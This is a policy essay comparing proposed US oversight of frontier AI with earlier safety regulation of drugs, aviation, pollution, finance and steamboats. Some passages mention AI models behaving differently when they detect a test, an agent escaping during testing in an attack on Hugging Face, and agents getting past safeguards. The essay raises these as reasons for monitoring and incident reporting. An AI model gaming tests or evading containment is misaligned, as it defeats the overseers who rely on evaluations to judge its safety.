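Of the three cases, only the internet and early climate forecasts bear directly on whether to act before harm appears. The evidence against tobacco was public by 1954 and the government was slow to use it, which is an argument for disclosure and against industry influence. In all three cases, the early warnings also proved right. The scientists who called for limits on recombinant DNA soon thought they had overestimated the danger, and a study that included their case would look less one-sided. Chisholm makes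 the opposite selection, listing faded panics about printing, photography and airplanes. Neither side has counted how often early warnings come true, which a legislator would want to know.

Seat belts are a useful example because they save about 8,900 American lives a year without preventing people from using their cars. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968. Bommasani and colleagues think society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

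### How much changes during a delay?

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives a way to estimate how much AI changes while a legislature deliberates. The paper, from the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year, so over *m* months it falls by a factor of 13^(*m*/12). The table applies this formula to three intervals between a disaster and a law, starting from a task that costs $1,000.

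| Interval after a disaster | Months | Fall in cost | Final cost of a $1,000 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir deaths to the drug act of 1938 | 9 | 7-fold | $146 |
| Farmington explosion to the coal mine act of 1969 | 13 | 16-fold | $62 |
| Grand Canyon collision to the aviation act of 1958 | 26 | 260-fold | $4 |

These laws passed quickly, yet a similar delay today could put an ability that only a rich company can now afford within a small criminal group's budget. How fast the cost would fall is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. At the lowest rate, the cost would fall only 13-fold in 26 months.

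The calculation cannot sensibly be extended over the EPA's 22-year regulatory lag. The cost would fall by a factor of 3 followed by 24 zeros, which would bring a $1,000 task to far less than a billionth of a billionth of a cent. Detailed data cover only about three years, and the decline slows the longer AI has had an ability. Roodman and Bye find that the cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The cost of passing a 2026 test is also unlikely to matter in 2048.

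Rapid change is also a reason to keep technical details out of statutes. A law that names a particular test or model size could be out of date before the first inspection under it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They want to reform institutions so that they can adapt, and to make society more resilient to AI failures and misuse. They also plan to test how well AI can do AI research, as an early warning of faster progress.

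They say little about earlier safety regulation, though Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument suggests that there is more time to study AI's effects on jobs or medicine than the fall in cost implies. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because criminals can use a new tool without first reorganizing an institution such as a hospital or persuading a regulator.

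### How AI differs from earlier industries

Speed is the most obvious difference. Wheeler notes that the spindle, a basic machine of the first Industrial Revolution, took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, which gave governments time to adjust.

AI also has unusually many uses. A single AI model can write software, advise patients and help run a factory, whereas leaded gasoline had one use and aircraft have a few. Wheeler concludes that one agency cannot oversee all of this and that every part of government will have to take a share. That seems to go a little too far, since OSHA regulates nearly every industry. But OSHA deals only with harm to workers, and covering so many industries slows it down.

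Nuclear power is a closer precedent for AI than factories or cars because the armed forces want AI as well. The government controlled reactors from the start because of the bomb, but it neglected the uranium miners. Military value seems to speed up control of anything an enemy might steal, but it does less to protect the people nearby. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 fit this pattern.

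Military rivalry also makes a country reluctant to restrain itself unless its rivals do too. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, observes that bans on specific uses have worked better than broader efforts, and that a ban on AI in the command of nuclear weapons seems to be gaining support. The difficulty is defining the harm that a ban should prevent.

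AI developers have warned the public about their own products, which Ethyl never did. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. The next month, Anthropic released a model with extra safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them. Such warnings weaken the comparison with tobacco and give legislators evidence that critics of leaded gasoline lacked in 1925.

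But a company can be frank about future catastrophes and still keep quiet about a recent accident, as OpenAI did with RubyGems. Warnings about the future also do a developer little harm as long as they don't lead to a law, and they draw attention to how powerful its models are.

People can do less to protect themselves from AI than from some earlier products. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a smoker can quit and a driver can wear a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society. A state can also enforce a building code within its borders much more easily than it can keep out software.

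Other AI harms resemble pollution because they are slow and widespread. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) argues that robots running on general AI models will take over tasks within jobs instead of whole jobs, which makes the disruption harder to see. The company that controls the model may also be far from the workplace the model changes. If AI slowly weakened people's skills or judgment, researchers would need to compare users with non-users, who may soon be hard to find. Researchers studying lead in the early 1970s had the same trouble finding unexposed people.

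### Laws that produce evidence first

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with an AI system, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which can produce the missing evidence.

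Some invented figures show why. Suppose a strict rule would cost $1 billion a year and fully prevent a danger that has a 5% chance of being real. If the danger is real, it will do $10 billion of damage, spread evenly over the year it takes to find out. Waiting then has an expected cost of $500 million, which is less than the cost of the rule. Now suppose a $50 million reporting law would reveal whether the danger is real in six months, in time to stop the rest of the damage. The law would save an expected $250 million, so it is worth having even though the strict rule is not. If the damage would be $100 billion, waiting has an expected cost of $5 billion and the strict rule is worth having at once.

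These sums assume that Congress would drop the strict rule after a year if the danger turned out not to be real. Parliament took 31 years to exempt light vehicles from the Red Flag Act. If Congress took as long to drop a mistaken rule, the rule would cost $31 billion.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, such as government registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they found that the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety. Under the 2024 article's standard, only "highly committal" policies needed strong evidence, which left room for most of the list. Bommasani then helped write the California report, which recommends public disclosure, outside assessments and a system for reporting harm. Newsom signed SB 53 three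 months later, a year after he had vetoed the stricter bill.

Requiring records could also make existing law work better. Lawyers often advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a risk can help plaintiffs win a lawsuit. Relying on liability alone therefore gives developers a reason to avoid examining their own risks closely. If every developer has to write a risk assessment, a court can compare a careless company's assessment with those of its competitors.

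Developers may object that the paperwork is burdensome or will lead to stricter rules later. The first objection is weak for large companies, several of which have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. It is stronger for small ones, which is why many proposals apply only above a certain cost or amount of computing. Casper and colleagues answer the second objection by noting that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded legislators they were needed.

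A more worrying possibility is that SB 53 will not lead to stronger rules. The research laws on mining in 1910 and air pollution in 1955 did not lead to strong rules for many years, though unlike SB 53 they did not require companies to report anything. The 2024 article proposed a partial remedy, which was to write a blueprint in advance of policy responses to different conditions. Casper and colleagues call its proposals too vague to use, and as written they are. But a law that specified what evidence would trigger a stricter rule would be harder to ignore than one that only required reports.

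Reporting helps least with a sudden catastrophe, because the first incident reported might be the catastrophe itself. For dangers like that, legislators have to rely on tests and forecasts, as Congress did with private reactors.

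## What does the history suggest about how to test and oversee AI?

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies each cited an older regulator as an example to follow. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before release. Hassabis cited the body that oversees stockbrokers, and Amodei cited the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Other analysts prefer drug approval, accounting or the EPA. Each of these systems depends on conditions that AI may lack, such as a product that stays the same after testing.

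### Approving models like drugs

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who studied the origins of the 1938 drug law, and Carson Ezell consider the best-known precedent, the FDA's approval of new drugs. Under what they call approval regulation, a company must run experiments, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the product can be sold. If the results were inconclusive, an AI model would stay off the market, as a new medicine does. The table shows what the main parts of a drug application might become for an AI model.

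| | New medicine | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A fixed chemical at a stated dose for a stated disease | A trained model, plus the instructions, tools and safeguards around it |
| Trial | Patients randomly given the drug or a comparison treatment | Attacks by expert testers; novices attempting a dangerous task with or without the model |
| Endpoint (the outcome measured) | Survival, or another change in health | Success at hacking, or at planning a biological weapon |

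Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's system would fit AI if Congress copied it unchanged, partly because an AI product is hard to define. A developer can retrain a model after release, and a customer can connect it to new tools. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* notes that even experts can struggle to separate a model from the software that controls access to it. It proposes holding whoever provides the model to the public responsible. That would settle whom to regulate, but not which changes need a new approval. The FDA lets makers of medical devices that contain AI agree with it in advance on some changes, but those devices usually do one job, such as reading a scan.

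Choosing what outcome to measure is harder still, because testers can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a model causes one. They have to measure a substitute. Medicine also uses substitutes, and they can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. A large trial in 1989 found that patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

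The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) focuses more on how the FDA gets its evidence. Because the agency controls entry to the market, companies have to run studies they would otherwise have little reason to pay for. This is the best argument for copying the FDA. But the agency also weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for a particular disease, and nobody can list the benefits of a model that does thousands of tasks.

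Approval before sale would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the agent got out while its developer was still testing it. Thalidomide similarly reached American patients while it was still an experimental drug. The FDA then began requiring companies to submit their plans before testing a drug on people. For AI, requiring permission to begin a dangerous test may be a more useful precedent than requiring permission to sell.

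### Can a test support a legal standard?

A test is a good basis for a legal standard if different testers get similar results and those results predict what happens in ordinary use. Tests of frontier AI do not yet reliably meet these conditions. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy find no settled science of frontier assessment. New models soon reach the top score on a test, testers often do not report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can be out of date once the system changes. One of the three was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and another was the chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute, so these two are unlikely to oppose testing.

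A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from the expert panel led by Yoshua Bengio, warned that this had become more common. The EPA faced a similar problem in 2015, when it accused Volkswagen of programming nearly half a million diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleaner during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary drives. An AI regulator would likewise need to monitor models in use. Unlike the cars' software, a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone programming it to.

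Testing is much better at proving danger than safety. If testers try *n* randomly chosen uses and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. If people used the model 100 million times a day, that rate would mean about 30,000 failures a day. Attackers look for uses that fail instead of choosing at random, so the real risk could be higher.

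Regulators faced a comparable problem with chemicals. In the 1970s they fed rats large doses and had to estimate what small doses would do to people. In 1978 a National Academy of Sciences committee reported estimates of how many extra cancers saccharin, an artificial sweetener, would cause among Americans over a lifetime. The estimates ranged from 0.22 cases to more than 1.1 million, mainly because of differences in the formula used to convert rat doses into human risk.

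In 1983 another Academy committee set out a common procedure for assessing chemicals in a report that regulators call the Red Book. An agency first asks whether a chemical can cause a disease, then how the risk changes with the dose, and how much of the chemical people are exposed to. It then combines the answers into an estimate of the risk and describes the uncertainty. The committee wanted agencies to write down their standard assumptions in advance. It rejected an industry proposal for a central panel of scientists to assess chemicals for every agency. The EPA issued its cancer guidelines in 1986 and did not finish a major revision until 2005.

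The common procedure made estimates easier to compare but didn't guarantee they were correct. AI testers similarly need to agree on how many attempts they get, which tools the model can use and whether its safeguards are on. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find it unclear who should standardize what, and when. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, a project that will write specifications for outside assessors.

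Congress does not need to wait for this work to finish before requiring certain tests and restricting models that demonstrate a dangerous ability. But passing those tests is not nearly enough evidence to certify a model as safe. Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on a single day, and labeling early findings as provisional.

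### Learning from accidents

Tests will miss some dangers, so a regulator also needs to learn from failures. Aviation has the most developed system for this. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

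The FAA then created a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days usually avoids a penalty. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately. It cannot write rules, so it can criticize the FAA's rules without defending its own work. Manufacturers and airlines lend it technical staff, but their lawyers may not take part in the investigations.

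An AI version would need a similar place to report near misses, such as an agent getting past one safeguard before another stops it. An independent board would investigate serious incidents and would have access to the developer's records and a copy of the model. Investigators could run the model in the same situation hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a crashed plane.

However, an AI incident is easier to hide than a plane crash, and the RubyGems attack went unreported. A system for AI would therefore need penalties for failing to report incidents as well as protection for people who report them. It would also have to work quickly, because developers often replace a model within a year, while airlines fly the same design for decades. Publishing details of a flaw could help attackers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified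 details for officials.

Amodei wants to copy how the FAA approves aircraft as well as how it learns from accidents. Coin Insider reports that his plan would require outside audits of the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The plan would also let the government block or reverse a release. But the FAA has long let manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work. Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing gave the agency incomplete information about new flight control software. An AI agency with few experts of its own would be tempted to delegate in the same way.

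### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

A developer that picks and pays its auditor has some control over the auditor, so the audit is not fully independent. Under the 1838 act, steamboat owners used this power to find lenient inspectors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Nguyen and colleagues consider this arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

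The best evidence on the question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required polluting plants to hire auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly selected group of plants, the auditor was assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced surprise rechecks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants cut their emissions.

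This strongly supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company. But while a pollution reading can be checked with a second visit, experts may honestly disagree about whether an AI developer's safeguards are good enough. Random assignment also needs enough auditors, and few organizations can test frontier models. One of them, METR, had a month of access to unreleased models from four developers in the spring of 2026, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.

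Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. They would also tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, so that a company could not withdraw either after a bad result. Today access usually requires the company's permission for each release.

Auditors also need a written standard to check against. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses accounting as a model for setting one. The profession set up an international standards committee in 1973. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, refused to recognize the committee's rules unless the committee became more independent. In 2001, a full-time board whose members gave up their jobs at accounting firms replaced the committee. Since 2009, public officials have been able to veto appointments to the board but not the standards it writes.

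Gadinis concludes that regulation follows from rules that companies already made for themselves. His example only partly supports this, since the committee in it reformed under pressure from a government agency. Independent standards also did not prevent the Enron accounting fraud of 2001, when Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning large consulting fees from the company as well. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors. California's plan to oversee organizations that verify AI risks is closer to that arrangement than to a standards board alone.

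### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, funded by its members, that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a similar body for AI, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. It would decide which models count as frontier models and update its tests perhaps every quarter. Eventually, it would write secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

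Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis does not explain what would happen if the testers had not finished after 30 days. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a drug if the regulator missed its deadline.

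The main attraction of a private body is speed. OSHA takes almost eight years on average to write a major standard, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking. A private body could also pay competitive salaries. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the salary of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which Congress will not pay a civil servant.

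But FINRA gets its power from federal securities law, which in practice forces most brokers to join. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the SEC can approve, edit or veto FINRA's rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that the SEC's control has grown over time and that expulsion from FINRA can put a firm out of business. AI developers already have a voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum, but an article in Lawfare points out that it lacks compulsory membership, legal authority and a government supervisor.

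The American electricity grid is a useful test of how much these powers matter. Power companies formed a reliability council in 1968, after a major blackout, but its rules had no legal force. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, and investigators found that companies had broken several of those rules. The industry had known for decades what good practice was, but its council could not make everyone follow it. In 2005 Congress provided for mandatory standards under a federal energy regulator.

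The companies are now preparing to start a safety organization without a government supervisor. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted a government-backed body running by the end of the year. The administration considered one, but Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) found that its tests, funding and relationship with the SEC were unclear. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order to create it, which has stalled. 李's Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes the delay to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

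Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) says the authority would set standards for testing, incident reports and certifying auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce these standards, and Meta would probably not be covered at first.

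Such a body could write useful tests, but it could do little about a company that refused to join. Agreements among competitors to delay products may also break antitrust law. A court might see an agreement to hold back dangerous AI models as similar to the carmakers' alleged agreement to hold back pollution controls.

Thomas would solve these problems with a statute. It would make membership compulsory, let companies cooperate on safety and give the body a government supervisor. If the body failed to write a rule by a deadline, the supervisor could write one. Independent board members would outnumber industry members, as they do 12 to 10 at FINRA. A fee on computing power would fund the body, so that it did not depend on a few developers for money.

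Even a supervised self-regulatory body can miss a great deal. Neither FINRA nor the SEC acted against Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud until he confessed in 2008 (Irwin 2012, *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets*). In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) accepts a self-regulatory organization as part of AI regulation but not all of it. That seems right, because the companies' own body could write tests quickly, but somebody outside the industry has to be able to reject them.

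### A new agency or an old one?

Thomas would build the supervisor from CAISI, the government's AI testing center, and keep it in the Commerce Department. He thinks the SEC has the right experience with self-regulation but cannot judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon. He thinks a new independent agency would be the cleanest choice but could take years to set up.

The history is a reason to worry about the Commerce Department overseeing AI, because the department also promotes American business. Nixon's advisers took pesticide regulation away from the Agriculture Department because it also promoted farming. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Thomas responds that an agency's location within government matters less now, because presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies. That addresses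 political control, but not the conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it, which concerned Nixon's advisers.

Gadinis argues that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answering to the White House, and that an AI agency therefore cannot be a credible regulator. But presidents could always fire the heads of the EPA and OSHA, and both agencies still reduced harm. Statutes and courts kept many of the agencies' rules in force under hostile presidents, but did much less to protect their staff and research. An AI law could protect more of an agency's work by requiring inspections and specifying a source of funding.

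Frontier AI developers would be easier to inspect than the millions of workplaces OSHA covers, because there are so few of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors in offices at nuclear plants, where they see daily operations but report to regional managers elsewhere. A similar inspector at each leading AI developer could watch internal tests as well as releases. Inspectors who work beside a company every day may come to see problems its way, so the regulator would need to rotate them regularly.

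One agency still could not oversee every use of AI. The FDA knows more about medical devices, and the FAA more about aircraft. A sensible division would have the AI agency oversee the most capable models and leave particular uses to the agencies that already regulate them.

### A federal minimum or one national rule?

Congress has often set minimum standards for places, which states may exceed, and uniform national rules for products. States may run stricter workplace programs than OSHA requires because a factory stands in one state, but most may not write their own exhaust limits because carmakers sell the same car everywhere. An AI model is more like a car, which supports letting federal law override some state rules on how developers build and test models, but not state rules on how a hospital or an employer uses them.

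US car emissions law also kept California as a second regulator alongside the federal government. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's limits if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. California can still act if federal officials do nothing, but it needs federal waivers, and in 2025 Congress voted to cancel several of them. A similar system for AI would give developers more certainty than 50 separate state laws, while allowing some states to avoid federal mistakes.

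OpenAI prefers what it calls "reverse federalism," according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress would write recent state laws into a federal statute and bar states from adding to them. This would turn early state rules into a national maximum while tests are still improving. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* would never let a federal standard fall below a level already set, although the whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

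A rule against lowering standards would protect against a hostile administration, but it could also preserve mistakes like the 1838 steamboat act's requirement for iron steering chains. An AI law needs a way to remove a requirement that turns out to be useless or harmful.

### SB 1047 and the steamboats

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have had to assess the risk of catastrophe and be able to shut a model down completely. A state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models would have worked out many of the details.

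The history of steamboat regulation suggests that a safety law can leave technical questions for later if it gives an expert body the job of answering them. The 1838 steamboat act had no agency to fill in the details, while the successful 1852 act had a board of experts who wrote detailed rules. One law review note attributes the 1838 act's failure to vagueness and criticizes SB 1047 for also leaving technical questions open. That lesson does not follow, because SB 1047's board might have played a similar role to the 1852 board, and some of the 1838 act's worst provisions were specific. The note itself argues in favor of the central inspection service of 1871 and of AI rules that officials can update.

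Its comparison of SB 1047 with the 1906 drug law is better in one respect. The 1906 law required companies to label dangerous ingredients, but not to show that a medicine was safe. SB 1047 required a risk assessment, but no official had to agree that a model was safe before release. Later drug laws support the view that the lack of such approval was a weakness, at least where reliable tests exist.

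SB 1047's computing threshold decided which developers the bill covered, not what they had to show, so the note is wrong to compare it with the drug law's attention to ingredients. But the threshold would have weakened as training costs fell. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Such a model would have escaped the bill once it cost less than $100 million, even if it was just as dangerous. An earlier version of the bill had also covered models that performed as well as the large ones, but legislators removed that clause.

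The note cites Britain's Red Flag Act as a warning against strict rules based on incomplete knowledge. This warning is in tension with the note's praise for approval before sale, since officials may have to judge a model before anyone has been hurt. Steamboat regulation shows the value of expert inspectors, and the drug laws show who loses when evidence is missing, but neither example can establish how dangerous an AI model is.

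### How the precedent changes the advice

Analysts usually pick precedents they already know. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tried to avoid this by ranking federal agencies. The EPA came first, and financial regulators took six of the next seven places. The FDA, the most popular model for AI regulation, ranked lower. It scored zero on how often its rules required officials to assess uncertainty.

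That result would lead an adviser to look to pollution and banking regulation instead of drug regulation. But the result depends on what they counted. They measured enforcement by fines against large listed companies, which probably favors agencies that regulate banks. They also tried to count rules about rare catastrophes, the main concern of frontier AI bills, but dropped that measure because it wasn't valid.

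Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND compared AI with four technologies in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024). The table gives the resemblance each comparison depends on and the policy it would suggest.

| Precedent | Why AI might resemble it | What that would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Great danger, and scarce equipment to control | License developers and guard the equipment |
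| Genetic engineering | Serious danger, but many people can do the work | Shared safety rules, with conditions on funding |
| Encryption | Software that is easy to copy across borders | Expect export controls to leak |
| The internet | Limited danger and many useful applications | Rely mostly on voluntary technical standards |

AI can resemble more than one of these at different times. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centers, which a government can find and license. But the cost of matching a given test score has been falling quickly, and anyone can copy a model once its weights are public. Licensing could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability for a year or two, which would help if governments used the time to repair vulnerable software or prepare for an epidemic. After that, regulators would have much less control over who could use the ability.
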